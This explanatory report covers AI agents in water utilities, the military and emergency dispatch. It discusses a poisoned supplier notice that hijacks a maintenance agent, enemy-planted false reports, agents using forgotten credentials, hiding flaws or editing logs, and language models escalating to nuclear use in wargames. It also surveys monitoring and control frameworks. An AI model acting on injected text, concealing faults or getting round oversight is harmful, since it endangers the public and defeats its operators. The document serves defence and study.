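
A trial could show whether defensive AI helps the operators who need it most. Eichenbaum wants the US government to help fund shared round-the-clock monitoring for small organisations. The government could do this for a randomly chosen group of water utilities a year before others, then compare how often intruders got into each group's systems and how long they stayed.

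## What is different in defence, intelligence and emergency services?

A water utility that suspects its agent has made a mistake can usually stop it and check. An air-defence crew or an emergency dispatcher may have only a minute to decide, and either a delay or a wrong decision can kill people. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also face opponents who work full-time to deceive them.

### What the Pentagon uses

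Military AI ranges from software that fills in forms to weapons that fire at targets, and the harm a mistake can cause varies just as widely.

| Use | Example | Possible result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | An agent books travel for a unit | A leaked plan, or supplies at the wrong base |
| Decision support | Software marks a possible target on a map | A commander orders a strike on the wrong building |
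| Weapons | An air-defence system fires at an incoming object | Deaths before anyone can intervene |

Office work is the best-documented use. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon intends its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. In September the platform had more than 2 million users in one week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

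Staff can also build their own agents. They made over 40,000 in the first week after Google's agent-building tool arrived on the platform and have deployed more than half a million since, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, which Google sponsored. These figures don't show how much the agents do on their own, and some may be little more than saved instructions and a few reference files, which wouldn't meet CAISI's definition of an agent.

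Decision-support tools are used closer to combat. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images and other data on a map and helps staff find targets. Developers are also working on language-model tools that help senior officials plan for scenarios and compare courses of action, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025). Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much intelligence agencies rely on such tools.

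The largest change in weapons is still only planned. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January for sending the president a choice of commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. If it does not do so in time, the memo allows Hegseth to delegate the powers he already has.

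It is hard to tell from the command's name how much its drones will decide on their own. Its approved mission is to supply cheap unmanned systems in large numbers, but a soldier can fly an unmanned aircraft by remote control and choose every target. People also disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) connects this disagreement with the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

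### Secrets, deception and speed

Intelligence agencies apply least privilege to secrets by dividing them into compartments. An agent is most useful when it can search across many files, but that access undermines the compartments.

An agent can infer secrets from unclassified facts. Suppose an army brigade's agent can read travel bookings, fuel orders and leave requests. If 400 soldiers must be back from leave on the same Friday, and the brigade has ordered fuel at a port for the Saturday, the agent can work out when the brigade will deploy. An attacker who hijacks the agent needs to extract only that date, which is much harder to detect than the theft of thousands of documents. The brigade could use a separate agent for each kind of record, but the risk returns if another agent combines their reports.

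An enemy can also mislead an agent by feeding it false information, without hijacking it. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment and fake radio traffic to make Germany expect an attack near Calais. An enemy today might plant a false report of troop movements. A filter against prompt injection would not catch the report because it contains no hidden instructions, and an agent that summarised it accurately would pass on the false information.

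Repetition makes this worse. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack at 10%, and a type of report is four times as likely to appear if the attack is real. One report should raise the chance to 31%, and three independent ones should raise it to 88%. If the enemy plants one story and three websites copy it, an agent that counts the copies as independent reports will be far too confident. Human analysts make the same mistake, but an agent can read many more copies and may have no way to trace them to one origin.

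Air defence shows what can happen when operators have little time to check a machine's output. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot system mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile. Its crew fired, killing both airmen. Less than two weeks later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy jet and killed the pilot. Neither case involved generative AI, and people were supervising the system in both. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

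*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) concludes that training in decision-making and AI can make people less likely to trust an automated system too much. It compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on this error and on the opposite one, rejecting the system's advice too readily. The paper calls for similar experiments with officers further into their careers, who may react differently.

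### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An armed force that depends on a private company's model can lose access to it without any attack. This happened in 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over how the military could use Claude.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. When talks failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national-security systems, and GenAI.mil went ahead without Claude.

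The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that the law, not a supplier, should decide what the military may do. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they need it, and a company can change a model's behaviour in an update. Anthropic can reply that some lawful uses may still be unsafe or abusive, and that a supplier may refuse to sell for them. Such a refusal would justify the Pentagon in buying from someone else. Two courts have given different answers on whether it also justifies branding the company a security risk, because the Pentagon relied on two separate legal grounds.

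In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that one of the two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation, and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it doing work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

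The Pentagon says it is building its systems to avoid being locked in to any one supplier, and GenAI.mil now has three suppliers. That protects more against disruption for a soldier who wants a chatbot than for a unit that relies on a particular agent. An agent built with Google's tool may not behave the same way on another company's model, so staff would have to test it again. At one hour each, retesting half a million agents would take about 280 people a full year. Many of those agents are probably idle or trivial, so the Pentagon could start by finding out which ones matter.

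### Models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders in a crisis. In an early study, summarised by Elbaum and Panter, Rivera and colleagues had five models each play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in no predictable pattern. Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have also escalated.

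Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, then announced an intention and chose an action that could differ from it. Both sides moved at once, and the game occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

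| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is based on only 14 plays, counting both sides of the game in which a model faced itself. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never did, but simulated accidents escalated two of its nuclear moves to that level. No model ever used any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

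GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne could not isolate the effect of time. But the result is a good reason to test any AI military adviser under time pressure, because a model that looks cautious without a deadline may not stay cautious with one.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of a long game. Experts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. The researchers put real countries in the leading role and asked eight models every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% of answers and GLM in 23%. Every model chose nuclear use itself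 in less than 2% of answers.

The two studies' results differ partly because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave models repeated chances to use nuclear weapons. A model with an independent 2% chance of using them on each turn would do so in about 28% of 16-turn games. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies and used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, so the setup of those games probably mattered too. Every game ended with a winner, and a model that held back could lose territory.

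The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asks only once would have no sign that the next answer might be different. Answers also varied by country. Averaged over all models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the variation may be appropriate.

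Prompt wording can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter reran a version of the early wargame with Mistral-7B, a small open model. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Ten runs per setting on one small model are too few to support that conclusion, but they show that a simple precaution is worth testing. The language of the prompt may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the last move of a fixed game, and some recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

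The games did not reproduce a real chain of command. The models had no lawyers, allies or staff to argue with, and no lives depended on their choices. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of nuclear decisions, and Payne points out that nobody proposes handing them to a language model. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of diplomacy. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models picked it 19% of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions. Their study had no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether models are more aggressive than generals.

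For these reasons, the experiments are poor evidence that AI will start a nuclear war, but they are better evidence about AI's role as an adviser. A model that drafts three options for a commander influences the decision even if it has no authority, because the commander may never see the options it left out. The armed forces can test this by giving the same exercise and deadline to staff with and without the tool, then comparing their plans.

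### The rules on military AI

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive permits autonomous weapons without requiring a person to approve each shot, but it does require realistic testing. Most of these weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, although some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt from that approval.

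The directive also leaves out much of what an AI agent might do. It excludes cyber weapons, so it does not cover an agent that attacks an enemy's computers. An agent that only proposes targets does not count as an autonomous weapon, even if tired officers approve every target.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across defence and intelligence and mainly aims to speed up adoption. According to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, it directs the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and to bring in advanced models from several suppliers more quickly. Anyone relying on the directive's 2023 wording should check for a newer version. The 120-day deadline for the procurement review passed on 3 October.

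NSPM-11 also requires systems in use to be robust, steerable and controllable, and to preserve clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). These aims are sensible but do not specify who tests a system or what counts as passing. Some of that detail may come from a separate policy on AI in national-security systems, which the memorandum orders officials to write. NSPM-11 also revokes the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The Five Eyes guide also addresses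 defence organisations, but it is only advisory.

### Emergency calls

American emergency centres answer 911 calls and usually a separate number for matters such as noise, parking and lost property. The same staff often handle both, so a run of noise complaints can delay them in answering a call about a cardiac arrest. Several companies sell voice agents that answer the non-emergency line, ask questions and file a report. By 2025, dispatch centres in Snohomish County, Washington, and Chattanooga, Tennessee, were using one from the start-up Aurelian. Other tools transcribe or translate a 911 call while a dispatcher handles it, or group the calls when many drivers report the same crash.

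Some of the best measurements of AI in emergency calls come from an older system that only advises dispatchers, and they show that good results on recordings don't guarantee that patients will benefit. Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested software that detects signs of cardiac arrest. On recordings of about 108,600 calls, the software recognised 84% of arrests, compared with 73% for dispatchers, and did so about ten seconds sooner. In a randomised trial on live calls, published in 2021, dispatchers who received the software's alerts recognised 93.1% of the arrests it had detected, and those who received none recognised 90.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. About four in five alerts in the earlier test had been false alarms, which may have led dispatchers to discount them.

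Automation has also failed in emergency dispatch. In October 1992 the London Ambulance Service introduced software that chose which ambulance to send. The software lost track of vehicles, and some patients got two ambulances while others waited for hours. People called again to ask where the ambulance was, which slowed the system further, and within two days staff went back to assigning crews partly by hand. In the winter of 2022–23, iPhones and Apple Watches registered skiers' falls as car crashes and made so many automatic calls that they tied up dispatchers in Colorado. An AI agent could also lose track of the facts or pass on too many false alarms, although neither of these systems was an agent.

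Voice agents are usually required to transfer a call to a person as soon as they recognise an emergency. They may miss one, because people who call the non-emergency number have often decided that nothing serious is happening, and they may be wrong.

Suppose a woman calls that number because her father seems to have fallen asleep in his chair, is snoring strangely and won't wake up properly. He is in cardiac arrest, and the snoring sound is gasping, which can continue for some minutes after the arrest begins. Twenty seconds after dialling, she mentions that he won't wake. Transferring her to a dispatcher takes 15 seconds, and the dispatcher then needs 75 seconds to ask about his breathing and get her to start chest compressions.

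| Minutes and seconds after dialling | Agent transfers at first doubt | Agent finishes its questions first | Person answers, quiet night | Person answers, busy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call answered | 0:05 | 0:05 | 0:15 | 4:00 |
| Dispatcher on the line | 0:35 | 3:20 | 0:15 | 4:00 |
| Compressions begin | 1:50 | 4:35 | 1:30 | 5:15 |

Compressions start 2 minutes 45 seconds sooner with the cautious agent than with the one that finishes its form. The chance of surviving some kinds of cardiac arrest is commonly estimated to fall by 7% to 10% for every minute without resuscitation. Compounded over that delay, the father loses about a fifth to a quarter of his chance of survival, even though the slower agent has misunderstood nothing and would file a correct report.

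These times are invented, but they show why a centre needs to know its own queues before it can judge an agent. On the quiet night, a person is faster than either agent. On the busy night, even the slow agent is faster than waiting for a person, and the cautious agent saves more than three minutes. The cautious agent saves that much only if its transfers go ahead of routine calls.

A better rule is to transfer the call whenever the agent can't rule out an emergency, and also when the caller asks for a person, goes silent or can't be understood. This sends more harmless calls to dispatchers. If a centre gets 100,000 non-emergency calls a year and 500 of them hide an emergency, an agent that catches 98% of the emergencies will miss ten. If a stricter rule catches 99.6% but also transfers an extra 5% of the other calls, the agent will miss two, and dispatchers will take about 14 more calls a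 day. Most centres would probably accept that trade, but to know what they are trading, they have to review the calls the agent kept as well as the ones it transferred.

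## What baseline security practices have been proposed?

The Five Eyes guide of May 2026 is the main official advice on AI agents for operators of critical infrastructure. Its strongest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containing risk over efficiency.

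A utility that strictly followed the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk work might let an agent sort alarms and draft work orders, but would keep it away from the pump controls. The agencies also explain how to approve an agent's high-stakes actions, so they presumably expect some organisations to use agents for riskier work than they advise. They do not claim that such measures make high-risk uses safe.

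The agencies leave each organisation to decide which tasks are low-risk, and suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the software company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. Dayos's agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30% it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

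Such scores depend on judgement, and the password resets show how that judgement can go wrong. Criminals have often got into companies by persuading a help desk to reset someone's password. Staff can reverse the reset later, but they can't undo what the intruder did in the meantime.

### Five groups of risk and four stages of work

The Five Eyes guide sorts the risks into five groups.

| Risk group | What goes wrong | Example |
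|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | An email assistant can write to anybody's inbox |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | The system checks permissions once, at start-up |
| Behaviour | The agent acts in a harmful or unexpected way | The agent finds a security flaw and conceals it |
| Structure | Connections between agents and tools spread or multiply a failure | An attacker's input sets off so many tool calls that the system runs out of capacity |
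| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and the logs don't show which one erred |

The groups overlap, and one incident can involve all five. The guide's recommendations follow four stages of an agent's life:

- **Design.** Developers give the agent an identity, limit its permissions and decide where people can step in.
- **Develop.** Developers and vendors test the agent against hostile inputs, check the components they get from others, and build in logging and rollback.
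- **Deploy.** Vendors and operators work out how someone might attack the agent, isolate it from other systems and start it with little authority.
- **Operate.** Vendors and operators monitor the agent, check its outputs, approve its important actions and keep its permissions narrow.

A small utility will probably buy its agent, so its main job in the first two stages is to ask the seller good questions. But the guide contains more than 100 recommended practices and does not rank them, so a utility with two IT staff will have to choose among them with little help.

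IMDA recommends favoring limits that the surrounding software enforces over instructions to the model. For example, withholding the remote-access tool is safer than telling the agent not to use it. Model-based filters are still useful for dangers that are hard to define in a fixed rule, such as harmful text.

### How the main measures work

Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, based on a private key that its software never shares. When the agent connects to the work-order system, its software uses the key to sign data unique to that connection, and the system checks the signature against the matching public key. The system proves its identity to the agent in the same way. A central registry lists every agent and its role, and other systems reject any agent or key not listed there.

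Giving each agent its own identity lets the operator shut out one agent without affecting the others, and tell an agent's actions from an engineer's. Many people defeat this purpose by sharing their own passwords with agents, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, so that stolen keys and tokens are less useful. For example, an agent handling a bearing repair would receive a token that covers one station's records and one new work order, and that stops working when the job closes.

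NIST also warns that agents can find and use forgotten credentials, as one did at PocketOS. An operator therefore has to remove old tokens from its files and logs and limit the ones it deliberately gives the agent.

The Five Eyes guide recommends a central policy service, separate from the model, that decides on each request as it arrives. In one of the guide's scenarios, a customer-support system checks permissions only when it starts, and an attacker compromises a scheduling tool that the agent uses. Because the agent keeps relying on the old approval, the attacker can reach account-management functions, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

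The service should consider who made the request, as well as which agent is acting. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent permissions they lack themselves. This rule would stop the insider who told a patching agent to delete the firewall logs. But it is hard to apply in current systems when an agent works for several people with different permissions or creates sub-agents.

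A policy can also limit how much money an agent can transfer. At Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer before the payroll agent starts each month's run. Hardware outside the agent blocks anything above the ceiling. The agent also never sees salaries or bank details, so a hijacker cannot make it reveal them.

**Approved tools.** The operator lists the tools and versions that the agent may use, and the software refuses all others. The list specifies versions because an update can make a safe tool unsafe. The Five Eyes guide also calls for standard tool descriptions without persuasive language. These measures don't help if an attacker has compromised an approved version, as in the procurement scenario.

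Network segmentation uses firewalls to divide a network so that a hijacked agent can reach only the systems its segment has access to. IMDA describes a related measure at the drug company MSD, which by default confines agents built into purchased software to that software.

**Tamper-resistant logs.** An agent that can edit its own logs could hide a mistake or an attack. The Five Eyes agencies therefore recommend running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and requiring a person to review each deletion request before any log is deleted. Operators can also include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing an old entry leaves a visible mismatch. Logs mostly help after the event, and agents produce so much repetitive text that the important lines are hard to find.

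**Human approval.** The operator or designer, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The Five Eyes guide's examples of such actions include system resets and deleting critical records. The guide suggests approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by several agents and a person for high-stakes ones. However, agreement among agents that run on the same model is weak evidence that an action should go ahead.

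People also stop reading approval requests when they get too many. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send login prompts until the victim taps "approve". IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they decide. A reviewer who approves everything within three seconds is probably not checking. If no reviewer is available, the action should not go ahead.

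The agencies want an agent to stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, though this does little about errors the agent makes when it is confident. They also want separate monitoring software that can pause the agent or cut its permissions when it behaves unusually. For an agent that controls machinery, engineers must first work out what a safe stop would be, since halting a pump can also do harm.

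Rolling back an agent to an earlier version, including its instructions and memory, can keep it from repeating a mistake. Operators also need to prepare separately for undoing what the agent has already done, which requires backups, a record of each change, and an action that can be reversed.

**Authority in stages.** The operator starts the agent with little access, widens it as evidence accumulates and narrows it after failures. IMDA gives the example of GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, which introduced two coding agents in October 2025. At first only GovTech staff could use them, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During this phase GovTech set up central logging and a vetted way to connect outside tools. It then began a second phase, which will extend the agents to other agencies and later to contractors.

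A utility should decide in advance what record would justify each increase in an agent's authority. Otherwise, it may grant the increase simply because six months have passed without anyone noticing a problem.

### How the other frameworks compare

NIST is working on two sets of guidance that could become more precise than the Five Eyes guide. The first is a set of control overlays. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay specifies which security controls from NIST's large catalogue, SP 800-53, apply to a certain kind of system and how to adapt them. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists separate overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents. Only the overlay for predictive AI, the kind that might forecast demand for water, has reached even the outline stage.

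The second covers agent identity. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a possible project in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST has since released a summary of the comments it received and is still collecting feedback on what the project should produce, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), is a finished but general standard. Its 13 principles range from staff training to the disposal of old models, with "shall" marking requirements and "should" marking recommendations. The standard requires operators to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs, and to log what the system and its users do. It only recommends analysing those logs,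 so a utility could meet every requirement without anyone routinely reading them.

OWASP, an open community that publishes software security guidance, starts from attacks and failures. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) list ten risks, from hijacked goals to rogue agents. They say the risks are not theoretical and name a case for six of them. The evidence is thinner for the other four, which include cascading failures and forged messages between agents. The list also introduces "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. For a maintenance agent, least privilege would limit which records it can change, and least agency would also limit which changes it can make without asking.

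In September 2026, OWASP (2026) updated its separate list for applications built on language models, after comparing expert opinion with thousands of real incidents. "Excessive agency" now ranks third on the list. OWASP also took over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help enforce limits on agents while they run.

| Document | Latest version | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
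| Five Eyes guide | May 2026 | Covers agents from design to daily operation | Gives no order of priority |
| NIST control overlays | Project page of 20 October 2026 | Will adapt an established catalogue of controls | No agent overlay yet |
| NIST identity project | Concept paper of February 2026, with comments still open | Applies existing identity standards to agents | No finished guide |
| ETSI standard EN 304 223 | Version 2.1.1, December 2025 | Separates requirements from recommendations and assigns them to roles | No provisions specific to agents |
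| OWASP agentic list (Sotiropoulos and colleagues) | December 2025 | Names the attacks and failures to plan for | Follows types of risk, not stages of deployment |
| Singapore's framework (IMDA) | Version 1.5, updated 5 June 2026 | Has worked examples and ways to check human reviewers | No example of an agent that controls equipment |

The finished documents agree on narrow permissions and human oversight but differ more on how much risk to accept. The Five Eyes agencies advise against using agents for anything beyond low-risk tasks. IMDA tells organisations to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and ETSI lets operators consider the cost of a control. The Five Eyes approach is safer for services the public depends on, because if a water company misjudges its own risk, others may suffer some of the harm.

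The Five Eyes guide, the ETSI standard and Singapore's framework all call for testing, but none sets a pass mark. A utility could follow all three and still not know whether an agent that obeys one malicious notice in 200 is good enough.

### The water utility's agent, with controls

In the earlier example, a poisoned notice from a pump supplier reached a maintenance agent that could open work orders and start the remote-access tool for a pumping station. An operator following the Five Eyes agencies' first piece of advice would take that tool away from the agent, since remote access to a pumping station is not a low-risk task. The attacker would then have no direct route from the notice to the equipment.

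Suppose the utility applies the other measures but keeps the tool, because its engineers want the agent to open sessions for them during night call-outs.

| Measure at the utility | Step of the attack it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| A filter looks for hidden instructions | The agent reads a notice with a familiar kind of attack | New wording, or a false statement without instructions |
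| Each agent signs its messages with its own key | An outsider poses as the maintenance agent | The hijacked agent, which signs with its real key |
| Credentials cover one station and expire with the job | The attack reaches other stations, or a thief reuses a token | A wrong action at that station during the job |
| A policy service checks every call | The agent opens a session that no engineer requested | A work order, which the agent may create |
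| Only approved tools run | The agent installs a program that the notice recommends | Misuse of an approved tool |
| A firewall limits the agent's sessions to a display of readings | The agent sends a command to the pump | A change that a technician makes by hand |
| The agent cannot edit the logs | The attacker erases the evidence | The harm itself, if nobody reads the logs in time |
| An engineer approves any work order that changes a setting | A technician receives the false work order | Approval out of habit |
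| The agent stops and asks when its sources conflict | The agent acts on a notice that contradicts the pump's manual | A notice on something the manual doesn't cover |
| Staff can restore the agent's earlier memory | The false statement returns next month | Settings that technicians have already changed |
| The agent only drafts work orders in its first months | An early attack makes lasting changes | An attack after the utility has widened its authority |

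The remote session is now hard to exploit because the policy service and the firewall each block part of that route, so either can fail without the attacker gaining control of the pump. The false work order still gets past most of the measures, because creating work orders is the agent's job. Once the agent is allowed to do more than write drafts, stopping a plausible false order depends mainly on the engineer who approves it.

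The utility can make that engineer's job easier with "taint tracing", a practice IMDA recommends that maps how untrusted data can move through a system. With this map, the utility could mark every work order that draws on an outside document and send the engineer only the marked ones that change a setting. If the agent creates 50 work orders a day and five meet both conditions, an engineer with 50 minutes to spare can give each of them ten minutes instead of one. The engineer should also see the notice itself and confirm the change by calling the supplier on a number already on file, because a reply to the email would go to the attacker.

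That call matters because the attack doesn't need hidden instructions. The attacker could send false technical advice, much as fraudsters send companies new bank details in a supplier's name. The notice would come from the supplier's real address and contain nothing for a filter to find. A person who reads each notice before the agent does might spot odd advice, but could easily miss hidden text unless software has first revealed or removed it.

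Before relying on any of these measures, the utility can send its own agent harmless versions of the notice and record which control stops each one. IMDA describes similar trials. In one, Google and Singaporean agencies planted instructions in a malicious chatbot's replies, and their test agent sometimes went to whatever web address it was given. In another, testers logged in to a property company's system under seven accounts with different access rights and asked indirect questions to see whether the agent would reveal information from areas closed to that account. A utility could run the same test with its stations as the restricted areas.

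Some risk will remain even with these controls, as ETSI and IMDA acknowledge. The engineer's check matters just as much when the agent misreads a genuine notice. One utility's controls cannot protect the supplier's other customers, but the utility can use its logs to trace each work order to the notice that led to it. If it warns the other customers the same morning, they may be able to call their technicians back in time.

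## What further limits apply where software moves physical equipment?

The Five Eyes guide, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, mainly covers agents in IT environments. For advice on governing AI in operational technology, it refers readers to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries issued in December 2025. The CISA guidance is voluntary and covers machine learning in general, including language models and agents.

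### The December 2025 principles

The agencies set out four principles:

1. Understand AI, including how developers built the system and how it can fail, and train staff accordingly.
2. Decide whether the plant needs AI at all, and protect the data it would use.
3. Make people accountable for the system, and test it away from the live plant first.
4. Keep people involved in important decisions, and plan for the AI to fail.

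The guidance's firmest statement is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. By safety, the agencies mean physical safety. They warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions alone, partly because it can invent facts. Developers also usually build some randomness into language models, so the same readings can produce different advice at different times.

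CISA and its partners place predictive models, such as one that estimates when a bearing will wear out, closest to the machinery. Language models typically run on the business network, sometimes using data from the plant. But the agencies don't say exactly what counts as making a safety decision. If a model recommends a chlorine dose and an operator approves it with no way to check it, the operator has formally made the decision but in practice has left it to the model.

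Before buying AI, an operator should ask whether an established method would do the job. The agencies give the fictional example of software that must predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and rarely raise false alarms. The last requirement is hard to meet when checks are frequent. If the software checked a generator every hour, caught every real fault and gave a false alarm in 1% of checks, staff would get about 88 false alarms a year. With four real faults a year, that is 22 false alarms for each real one, and staff might start ignoring every alarm.

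Some operators will acquire AI without looking for it, because manufacturers now build it into control equipment. The agencies advise asking suppliers where the model runs, whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and whether the operator can switch the AI off.

### Deadlines, old equipment and restarts

Plant engineers have less freedom than IT departments to stop a faulty program, install a fix and restart it. Some plant systems must also respond faster than a language model can.

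When a short circuit hits a transmission line, relays and breakers typically have to isolate it in about a tenth of a second. An agent that needs four passes through a model, at three seconds each, takes 12 seconds, which is fast enough for a work order but too slow to isolate a short circuit. A model that is fast enough on average can still miss deadlines. If a process needs an answer every second and the model is late 0.1% of the time, it will miss about 86 deadlines a day. CISA warns that cloud services can add further delay, and that timing matters most when AI takes an active part in control.

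Industrial controllers and pumps often stay in service for 20 years or more. If a supplier replaced its AI model every two years, an operator would use ten models over a controller's 20 years of service. Each model might respond differently to the same instructions, so the operator would have to retest the agent after every change. A model can also become less accurate when the plant changes, for example after engineers install a new filter.

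Many plants have no convenient time to restart. People need water at night, and some refineries stop for major maintenance only once every few years. Restarting can also be dangerous, so a security fix that takes ten minutes in an office may wait months in a plant. The agencies recommend testing AI on separate equipment, first in simple simulations and then on real hardware, before trying it in production.

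### Independent safety systems

Many hazardous plants have a second set of controls, called a safety instrumented system, in case the first set fails. It has its own sensors, controller, and valves or switches. It usually performs a simple action, such as closing a fuel valve when the pressure passes a limit.

Engineers keep the safety system separate from the ordinary controls so that one fault is unlikely to disable both. Suppose the ordinary controls let the pressure rise too far once every ten years, and the safety system fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. An agent that can change both systems could raise the pressure and disable the protection with the same mistake. In the worst case, an accident would then happen once every ten years.

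In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached its safety controllers, the last line of protection, and planted malicious code in them. The attack, which involved no AI agent, was discovered after the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. A physical key switch could have blocked the reprogramming, but it was in the wrong position.

An agent can safely read a copy of the safety system's status, but it should have no account on the system and no network route to it. It should have no authority to order a bypass, which technicians sometimes use to test a sensor without stopping the plant. Otherwise, a technician following a false work order could switch off protection that the agent cannot reach itself.

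CISA and its partners tell operators to add the AI's possible failures to existing safety procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. They say little about how to keep safety systems independent.

### Data, fallback and skill

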